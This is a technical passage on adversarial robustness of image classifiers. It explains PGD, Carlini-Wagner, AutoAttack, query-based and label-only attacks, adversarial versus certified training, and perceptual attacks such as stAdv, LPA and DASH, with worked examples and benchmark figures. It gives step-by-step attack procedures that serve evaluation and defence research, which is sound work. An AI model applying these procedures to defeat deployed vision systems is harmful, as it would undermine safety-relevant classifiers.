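Steps 2 to 4 apply the update x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x))). An image counts as robust only if every restart fails. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

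The two-unit network from the section on proofs has the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 2 at the input (2, 1). Around that input the margin equals 2x₂, so PGD lowers x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. Starting from the input itself with α = 0.4, it makes the following progress:

| Step | x₂ at radius 0.6 | Margin | x₂ at radius 1.2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
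| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 (clipped) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 (clipped) | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

At radius 0.6 the attack gets stuck at a margin of 0.8 and fails. The linear bound had already proved that the prediction cannot change within this radius, so every other attack would fail too, but the attack's output doesn't show this. At radius 1.2 the attack succeeds on the third step, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network on (2, −0.2).

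An evaluator who stopped after two steps would have called the prediction robust at radius 1.2. The steps therefore have to be large or numerous enough to cross the ball. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use ten steps of 2/255 when they train networks for a radius of 8/255. Their attack can travel 20/255, which is enough to cross the ball's width of 16/255.

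### Looking for the smallest change

PGD tests one radius at a time. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack in 2017 that looks for the nearest adversarial example instead. In its ℓ2 version, it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second rewards progress towards an error. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack searches for the smallest c that produces a misclassification.

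In the two-unit network, lowering x₂ by s adds s² to the attack's objective and leaves a margin of 2(1 − s). With c = 0.5, the objective is smallest at s = 0.5, where the margin is still 1. With c = 1, it is smallest at s = 1, on the decision boundary, so the attack returns a distance of 1, which is exact for this network. On a larger network, the attack may miss a closer adversarial example, so the distance it returns is only an upper limit on the smallest adversarial distance.

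One run of such an attack gives results for every radius. If it finds distances of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 for three images, all three survive at radius 0.2, two at 0.5 and one at 1. These distances are easy to compare with certified radii, which are also specific to each image.

### Why attacks fail on fragile models

An attack can fail because it can't get useful gradients from the model. Multiplying both scores of the two-unit network by 100 changes neither the predictions nor the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But the margin at (2, 1) becomes 200, and the gradient of the loss then contains the factor 1/(1 + e^200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit program rounds to zero. PGD started at (2, 1) never moves, so the prediction would appear robust at any radius.

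Random restarts make the attack succeed in this small example because more than a quarter of the ball at radius 1.2 is close enough to the boundary to have a usable gradient. In an image with thousands of pixels, random starting points are rarely much closer to the boundary than the original. Using the margin as the loss is more reliable, because its gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident. Defensive distillation, a 2016 defence, inflated a network's scores in a similar way, and Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack defeated it.

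Rounding has a similar effect. If a defence rounds pixels to coarse steps before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers can run the model with the rounding in place but compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Other defences randomly crop, resize or add noise to each image. The gradient for one random draw may point in the wrong direction for the next, so the attacker has to average the gradient over many draws. Averaging 100 draws cuts the random error to about a tenth of what it is for a single draw.

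An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry broke all thirteen defences they examined from three major conferences. The defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, so even a sincere attempt to break one's own defence can miss an attack that works. Because the thirteen weren't a random sample, the count isn't a failure rate.

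Some results are a sign that the attack, not the attacker's limit, is holding up the model's score:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, although PGD searches much more.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. In the two-unit network with inflated scores, a twelfth of the ball at radius 1.2 is misclassified, so 50 random inputs would find an example 99% of the time.
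- Accuracy stays high at an enormous radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so at most a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set can survive.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the evaluator adds steps or restarts, which means that the search hasn't finished.

An evaluation with none of these signs can still be wrong, because they catch only the common mistakes.

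### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack by hand. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual classification loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and, when progress stalls, returns to the best point so far and halves the step.
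2. **APGD-T** uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes, one after another. Its loss divides a difference between two scores by another difference between the model's top scores, so multiplying every score by 100 has no effect.
3. **FAB-T** looks for the smallest successful change. It approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats while staying close to the original image.
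4. **Square Attack** ignores gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the margin falls. In AutoAttack it may try this up to 5,000 times per image.

The four attacks in AutoAttack have different weaknesses, so Square Attack may still work if hidden gradients stop the other three. On ordinary models, attacks that use less compute can give results close to AutoAttack's. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 PGD steps with a margin loss while fitting their scaling estimates, which gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

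AutoAttack still isn't adaptive. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For most entries the two are the same or nearly so, but there are exceptions among defences that add unusual components to a network:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | What lowered the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with BPDA |
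| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples made on the network it was built from |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE |

MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network on the board, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on its own. The addition appeared to gain 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but it gained nothing under the stronger attack. The neural ODE defence also seemed to improve its base network, from 66.56% to 71.28%, but ended up below it. An evaluator who tests an added component should therefore also attack the base network and try the resulting adversarial examples on the full model.

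### Attacks that see only outputs

Many attackers can't read a model's weights, but they can submit images and see its answers. The query budget is the number of times they may do this for one image. If the model returns scores, they can estimate its gradient by finite differences, changing one pixel slightly at a time and measuring how the margin changes.

For the two-unit network, this takes three queries. The margin is 2 at (2, 1), still 2 at (2.01, 1), and 2.02 at (2, 1.01). Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives the gradient (0, 2). In general, one gradient takes one query for the original image and one for each of its d values:

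| Input | Values (d) | Queries for one gradient | Queries for ten PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 3,073 | 30,730 |
| ImageNet image | 150,528 | 150,529 | 1,505,290 |

An attacker can estimate the gradient with fewer queries by perturbing all the pixels at once in random directions, but the estimate is less accurate. With n random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is roughly √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d. A hundred directions give about 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.026 on ImageNet. A small ℓ2 step along the estimate reduces the margin by only that fraction of what an equal step along the true gradient would achieve, so the same number of queries makes less progress on a larger image.

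Square Attack avoids estimating gradients altogether. Each query tests one large change directly, which is why a few thousand queries can be enough.

Label-only attacks are harder because the attacker sees only the predicted class. Most of them start from an input that the model already misclassifies and work back towards the original. For the two-unit network, suppose the original is (2, 1) and the misclassified input is (4, −1). The attacker halves the line between them ten times and locates the decision boundary at (3, 0), to within 0.003, at a distance of 1.41 from the original. The attacker then queries random points near (3, 0). On average the misclassified ones lie below it, so the attacker moves down by 1 and searches the line back to (2, 1) again. This gives (2.5, 0), at a distance of 1.12. Further rounds approach (2, 0), the nearest point on the boundary.

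Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, compared several label-only attacks at five budgets. Their own method, SQBA, also uses gradients from a substitute, a different network trained on the same task. The table shows the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on which each attack fooled a network called ResNet-18:

| Attack | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
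|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-Opt | 8.5% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 46.9% | 60.5% |
| SQBA | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 74.7% | 82.0% |

A result at a single query budget would be misleading. Sign-Opt does better than HopSkipJump at 100 queries but only about half as well at 1,000. HopSkipJump's success rate was also still climbing when the test ended, with a gain of almost 14 points between 750 and 1,000 queries. A curve of success rate against queries shows both the reversal and the continued rise, but it also needs a stated limit on the size of the change. In this test, the ℓ2 norm of the change could be up to 10% of the image's own ℓ2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, that limit is about 2.8, well above the largest ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can produce.

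Every cell of the table used the same network, yet the share of images that withstood the attack ranged from 98.8% to 18%. A query cap is an assumption about how many queries the attacker can make. It may reflect a price per query or a limit on each account, and under an account limit someone with ten accounts can make ten times as many queries. Park and colleagues point out that accelerated hardware can classify more than 1,000 images a second, so 1,000 queries may take very little time. SQBA does part of its work on the substitute, which doesn't count toward the cap, and no cap applies to an attacker who obtains the target's weights.

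Adversarial training can slow these attacks down. With a different substitute from the one in the table, SQBA fooled the original ResNet-18 on 79.2% of images at 1,000 queries. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the same version succeeded on only 22.5%, barely more than HopSkipJump's 22.1%. The substitute helped little, probably because its gradients no longer resembled the target's. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 67% compared with 93%. Out of all images, it classified about 52% correctly both before and after this SQBA attack, compared with 19% for the original network.

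### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacks to produce training data. At each step, the program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The goal is to solve

minimise over weights: average over images of (maximum over the ball of the loss).

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient at the altered image gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD may miss the maximum, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

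In the two-unit network at radius 0.6, the attack reduces the training example's margin from 2 to 0.8. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.37, and its slope with respect to the margin becomes 2.6 times as steep. The largest training updates therefore come from inputs near the decision boundary, even when the network classifies the original images easily.

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits adversarial training with the strongest empirical robustness of any defence. That robustness depends on training with altered images. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a network learned to copy the predictions of an adversarially trained "teacher" on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only. It reached 81.3% accuracy on those images, slightly above the teacher's 79.0%, but only 0.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.5%. When the network also saw altered images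 during training, its accuracy under attack was 41.6%.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, using ten attack steps makes each training step take about nine times as much compute. Training with FGSM instead takes much less, but it can cause a failure called catastrophic overfitting. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a network this way at 8/255 in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. About halfway through training, its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly fell almost to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose sharply. This happens because the network stops behaving roughly linearly inside the ball, so a single step no longer points towards an error and FGSM misses errors that multi-step attacks still find.

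Adding noise before the single step delays the collapse. In another experiment by De Palma and colleagues, a network trained with this variant had 37.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to networks trained with PGD. At 24/255 it had 0.2%, while a network trained with ten PGD steps had 15.1%.

### How far scale has taken it

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best entry from each year shows how the results have improved:

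| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026, but the board had no entries published after 2024, so a better model may exist that nobody has submitted. Some defences on the board also don't work. Four of those published in 2019 and 2020 have less than 2% robust accuracy.

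The leader comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it on 300 million generated images. To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants to fit, and B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains. By this estimate, robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

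Getting that far would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The leading model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and the exact figure is unreliable. The estimate supports the claim that scaling up current methods is impractical more strongly than the claim that 90% is a real limit.

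Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images, because the attack had made the rest look like something else. The study was small, but it is better evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change the true label than the lecture audience mentioned earlier. If the estimate is right, the leading model is about 16 points below human performance, and no sensible classifier should close the full 26-point gap to a perfect score.

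### Adversarial and certified training compared

The leader's 73.7% is far higher than the best certified accuracies at the same radius, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists as 35.8% for a ReLU network and 40.4% for SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This gap is weak evidence about the two kinds of training, because the leader is a very large network trained with 300 million extra images, while the certified ReLU networks have only seven layers.

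Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network both ways. The table compares EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training, with MTL-IBP, the certified method that mixes an attack loss with an interval loss:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | EDAC, unaltered | EDAC, attacked | MTL-IBP, unaltered | MTL-IBP, attacked | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
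| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.0% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

On the same network, certified training lowers accuracy under attack at 8/255 by about six points, so most of the leader's 38-point advantage comes from its size and its data. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost 25 points. It can't simply adopt the leader's size and data, because interval bounds get looser with every layer. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, a deeper network began training with an interval loss more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallow one.

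The size of the penalty also depends on the adversarial training baseline. Mao and colleagues' network trained with plain PGD had 35.9% accuracy under attack at 8/255, slightly less than MTL-IBP's. De Palma and colleagues trained the same type of network with ten-step PGD and got 40.1%. A researcher who used only the weaker baseline could conclude that certified training does not reduce empirical robustness.

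Mao and colleagues list certified accuracy as approximately zero for the adversarially trained networks because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds. Even if those ten images were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a certified accuracy as high as 26%. The result also reflects the limits of the verifier rather than the fragility of the networks.

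This leaves some doubt about which network is more robust. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy is between 35.4% and 36.0%. EDAC's is at most 42.5% but has no proven lower bound, so it could be lower than MTL-IBP's. That seems unlikely, since Marro and Lombardi found that attacks came close to the exact answer on small networks, but only a proof could rule it out.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can sometimes show which of two networks is more robust. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a network trained with TAPS, a certified training method, has 93.95% certified accuracy, while one trained with plain PGD has 93.83% accuracy under attack. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the TAPS network is more robust on this test set against all possible attacks inside the ball. The difference is only 12 images out of 10,000, which is too small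 to rank the two training methods.

De Palma and colleagues found a larger difference at large radii. They compared ten-step PGD with training on interval bounds alone, using the same seven-layer network and averaging five runs:

| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ radius | PGD, attacked | Interval bounds, attacked | Interval bounds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 16/255 | 21.1% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
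| 24/255 | 15.1% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

At 24/255, the certified accuracy of the interval-trained networks is higher than the attacked accuracy of the PGD-trained ones. But this advantage may have little practical use, because changes of about this size can make people see a different class. It also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where PGD training had 6.2% accuracy under attack at the same radius and interval training had 3.8%.

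Distillation can combine the two kinds of training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses an adversarially trained teacher as before, but also trains the second network to keep its interval bounds tight. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the second network was about seven points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images and two points less accurate under AutoAttack. But it had 28.2% certified accuracy, while the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the ten images it tried. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the second network was less accurate than its teacher by about 20 points on unaltered images and five under attack.

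## Searching with flexible perturbations

The attacks in the previous section change pixel values directly and measure the size of the change with a norm. A flexible attack can bend an image, recolour it or redraw part of it, and gradient-based search works for these changes too. The attacker writes the altered image as x′ = T(x, θ), where T is the type of change and θ holds its settings, then adjusts θ to increase the model's loss. To get the gradient for one setting, the program multiplies the loss gradient at each pixel by the rate at which that pixel changes with the setting, and adds up the products.

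An attacker who can change only the contrast can make the two-unit network misclassify the image (2, 1), where its margin is 2. Multiplying each pixel's distance from the mean of 1.5 by a factor s gives the image (1.5 + 0.5s, 1.5 − 0.5s). The margin's gradient with respect to the pixels is (0, 2), and the pixels change by (0.5, −0.5) per unit of s, so the margin falls by 1 per unit of s. At s = 3.2 the image is (3.1, −0.1) and the margin is −0.2, so the prediction is wrong.

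This change has an ℓ2 length of 1.56, whereas an attacker who can move in any direction needs a length only slightly more than 1. The contrast attacker can search fewer directions but can move any distance. This can help the attacker on photographs, because people may accept a large change in contrast more readily than a small amount of noise.

### Moving pixels

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack called stAdv that moves pixels. Each pixel of the altered image gets a displacement (Δu, Δv), which points to the place in the original from which it takes its value. A CIFAR-10 image needs 2,048 of these numbers. The place usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones:

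x′(i) = Σ_q x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|),

where (u, v) is the place and q runs over its four neighbours. A point a quarter of the way from a black pixel to a white one gets the value 0.25. Because the blend varies smoothly with the displacement, the attacker can compute a gradient for it.

The attack minimises

attack loss + τ · flow loss,

with τ = 0.05 in the main experiments. The attack loss is the amount by which the attacker's chosen class trails the best other class, and it stops falling once the chosen class leads. The flow loss adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. It lets a pen stroke bend but discourages its pixels from scattering. It doesn't limit the displacement itself, so shifting the whole image by ten pixels would cost nothing.

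The stAdv attack succeeded on about 99% of images against two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Against versions of the same networks trained with PGD at 8/255, it succeeded on 49% and 32%, compared with 21% and 14% for Carlini and Wagner's attack at that radius. Xiao and colleagues seem to have built the images on the ordinary networks and then tried them on the PGD-trained ones. If so, stAdv would probably succeed more often if the images were built directly on the PGD-trained networks.

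In a test of plausibility, people saw an original and an altered image side by side for two seconds and chose which looked more realistic. They picked the altered image 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. People judged only realism, so their answers don't show which class they saw in the images.

### Recolouring

Cassidy Laidlaw and Soheil Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces ReColorAdv, a colour attack that optimises a single function mapping old colours to new ones. Every pixel goes through the same function, so pixels of the same colour still match afterwards and a plain blue sky can't become speckled. Laidlaw and Feizi also limit how much any colour can change and require similar colours to change in similar ways.

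Other colour attacks rely on assumptions about how people perceive colour. *ColorFool* (2019) recolours separate regions of a photograph and doesn't need the model's gradients. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) combines spatial and colour changes by applying a displacement field to the colour information while leaving brightness in place.

### Editing a latent code

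A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. An attacker can find a code that reproduces the original photograph, then use the gradient of the classifier's loss, computed through the generative model, to find a nearby code whose image the classifier gets wrong. The new image tends to look plausible because the generative model learned to produce images like its training data, and limiting the change to the code keeps the image related to the original. The pixels can still change a lot, because a small change to the code can rotate a head or replace a background.

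Attacks on diffusion models alter the image's internal representation, which changes the course of the denoising. They can be slow because the gradient may have to pass back through many denoising steps. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) measured 12 to 20 seconds per image for one such attack, DiffAttack, and at most 0.6 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Some simple arithmetic for a CIFAR-10 image shows how large these changes can be in pixel norms:

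| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball attack that shifts every value by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Moving one full-height edge between black and white by a quarter of a pixel | 64/255 | 2.4 |
| Recolouring that shifts every value by 0.06 | 15/255 | 3.3 |
| Redrawing a quarter of the image, with each value there changing by 0.3 | 77/255 | 8.3 |

All three flexible changes leave the usual norm ball, and the quarter-pixel shift would be hard to see.

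### Searching under a perceptual limit

A limit on displacement is hard to compare with a limit on colour. An attacker can instead allow any change to the pixels and put one limit on perceptual distance:

maximise L(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here L is the classifier's loss and d is a perceptual distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS for d, and for L the highest wrong score minus the true class's score. PGD can return to an ℓ∞ ball by clipping pixels, but no simple formula does this for LPIPS, which is itself the output of a network. Their Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) therefore replaces the limit with a penalty:

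maximise L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the original image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective.
3. Move a tiny distance in that direction to see how fast LPIPS grows, then scale the real step to a chosen LPIPS length. The steps shrink from ε to ε/10 during a round.
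4. After 40 steps, check the distance. If the image is outside the limit, multiply λ by ten.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for five rounds in all, which can take λ as high as 100.
6. If the image is still outside, pull it back. One way is to halve the line between it and the original repeatedly until the program finds a point just within the limit.

The two-unit network shows why λ has to grow. Suppose the attacker lowers x₂ by s, the perceptual distance is s, and the limit is 1.2. Each unit of s adds 2 to the loss, and each unit beyond the limit also adds λ to the penalty. With λ at 0.01, 0.1 or 1, the attacker's objective, the loss minus the penalty, keeps rising past the limit. With λ at 10, it falls by 8 for each unit past the limit, so the attack settles at s = 1.2, where the margin is −0.4 and the prediction is wrong.

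Laidlaw and colleagues also built a perceptual version of PGD, called PPGD, which pulls the image back within the allowed perceptual distance after each step. Against one network, PPGD left an accuracy of 45.2% when it used the halving method to pull the image back, and 28.7% when it used another method. As with norm-ball attacks, a high accuracy may only mean that the search was poor.

### What people noticed

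The main experiment used ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. People saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4% of the time.

Each attack had a small, a medium and a large limit. These are the results for the medium ones, including an attack that changes the numbers stored in JPEG compression:

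| Attack | Limit | Answers of "different" | Success against a network trained for that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| ℓ2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| stAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

LPA is by far the strongest attack here. Laidlaw and colleagues call its images imperceptible, but people noticed more than a quarter of them. (They also noticed 39% of ℓ∞ changes at 8/255, so the usual norm ball isn't invisible either.)

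Across the attacks, average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of changes that people noticed. This supports using LPIPS to compare types of attack. It is weaker evidence for using LPIPS on individual images, because the calculation used one average for each combination of attack and limit.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues then used a shortened LPA for adversarial training. It makes a single run with λ rising from 1 to 10, and it never pulls images back inside the limit. Here are the accuracies on ImageNet-100, in per cent, at the medium limits:

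| Training | Unaltered | stAdv | ReColorAdv | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| stAdv | 77.1 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

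An image counts in the "all five" column only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the five attacks in the preceding columns. The perceptually trained network has the best result in that column, even though its training used none of the five attacks. Its advantage comes from the warping and colour attacks, since the ℓ2-trained network does slightly better on the other three and on unaltered images.

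Perceptual training barely protected the network against LPA, which left it with 2.4% accuracy. The training made the network robust to several weaker attacks but not to every image within the LPIPS limit.

The size of the perturbations used in training also mattered. On CIFAR-10, lowering the LPIPS limit in training from 0.5 to 0.4 cut accuracy against all the non-perceptual attacks together from 21.9% to 4.9%. A network trained on stAdv at double the usual limit reached 76.1% accuracy against stAdv at the usual limit, compared with 64.5% for the best perceptually trained network. Some of the gain from perceptual training may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than from the perceptual distance.

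### Whether norm-ball training carries over

In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, ℓ∞ training helped against recolouring but hardly at all against warps. ℓ2 training helped against a wider range of attacks but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for testing models against attacks not used in their training. The defences of the time gave little protection. A later revision, led by Max Kaufmann, added eighteen new attacks outside the ℓp norms.

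Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, because one attack may simply be weaker than another. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by that of networks trained against the attack in question, adding up results over several sizes. A rough version with the figures above uses the stAdv-trained network's 65.3% and a ReColorAdv-trained network's 69.3% as references:

| Training | Relative accuracy, stAdv | Relative accuracy, ReColorAdv |
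|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7% | 54% |
| ℓ2 | 35% | 45% |
| Perceptual | 79% | 65% |

More recently, Nafi and colleagues ran three diffusion attacks on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. One network came from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best model leads that leaderboard. DiffAttack succeeded on 74% of images against this network and about 82% to 83% against two others. AdvAD succeeded on 61% against it and 67% against the others. For both attacks, the altered images' average similarity to the originals was about the same for all three networks, so training for the ℓ∞ ball seems to have helped a little. The gap was much larger for DiffPGD, which succeeded on 53% of images against Bartoldson and colleagues' network and about 76% against the others. But DiffPGD also changed the images far less on that network, so this gap is weaker evidence that the training helped.

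### Combining pixel attacks

DASH, Nafi and colleagues' own method, builds a flexible attack from existing norm-based ones:

1. Run ten attacks on the image, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and keep an unchanged copy as an eleventh option.
2. Average the resulting images, giving each attack a learned weight.
3. Use the average as the starting image for the next stage. The main version has three stages.
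4. Adjust the weights to minimise 1.3 × (confidence in the true class) + (1 − SSIM).

The last step penalises low similarity but sets no firm limit on it. If a model starts with 90% confidence in the true class, the untouched image has a loss of 1.17. An image that removes all this confidence but has an SSIM of zero has a lower, and therefore better, loss of 1. Nafi and colleagues also use an SSIM threshold during training, but say they can't strictly clip an image to such a threshold. Moving the image back towards the original, as LPA can, would enforce the limit, but some images would then no longer fool the model.

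These are their results on Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with SSIM on a scale up to 100:

| Attack | Success | Success after JPEG compression | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.3% | 61.6% | 95.3 | 0.021 |
| AutoAttack | 73.2% | 71.9% | 87.5 | 0.026 |
| DiffAttack | 73.6% | 73.3% | 82.9 | 0.037 |
| AdvAD | 61.3% | 60.7% | 83.5 | 0.027 |
| DASH | 97.6% | 97.3% | 93.9 | 0.013 |

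DASH barely beats the 2017 attack on uncompressed images. Its lead is larger after compression, but that doesn't show that it would beat a version of the 2017 attack adapted to compression. When Xiao and colleagues faced a similar defence, a blur filter, they included the filter in the search, and stAdv again succeeded nearly every time.

The results are also consistent with the network's score inside the norm ball. AutoAttack succeeded on 73% of images here, but when limited to changes of 8/255 it leaves Bartoldson and colleagues' leading model 73.7% accurate, so Nafi and colleagues almost certainly allowed it larger changes. DASH can also exceed 8/255, because its ℓ∞ attacks may change each pixel by 7/255 per stage, or up to 21/255 over three stages.

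This extra reach may also explain why, on a CIFAR-100 network, success rose from 73% with one stage to 100% with two, while mean SSIM fell from 98.5 to 94.6. Nafi and colleagues suggest that a second stage helps the search escape poor solutions. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving the one-stage version the same total pixel budget as the two-stage version.

### When the search exploits the distance

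An attack under a perceptual limit searches for images that fool the classifier and stay within a set perceptual distance of the original. It may find images that look different to people even though the measured distance is small. This can happen with the two-unit network if the perceptual distance is computed from its activations. The activations are 3 and 0 at both (1, 2) and (0, 3), so the distance between these inputs is zero, even though both pixels differ by 1.

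LPA and PPGD had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed 27% of LPA's changes and only 9% of PPGD's. LPA may have found changes that are more noticeable than their LPIPS distances suggest, or PPGD's changes may have stayed further below the limit. Comparing images with the same measured LPIPS distance would help distinguish these explanations.

Other learned distances have similar weaknesses. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a distance that combines three vision transformers. When used to judge which of two pictures is closer to a reference picture, DreamSim normally agrees with people 96% of the time. Changing the reference by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 reduced agreement to 46%, and a distance of 2 reduced it to 1%. In another test, changes of size 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy to about 0.6, a value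 typical of pictures with different contents.

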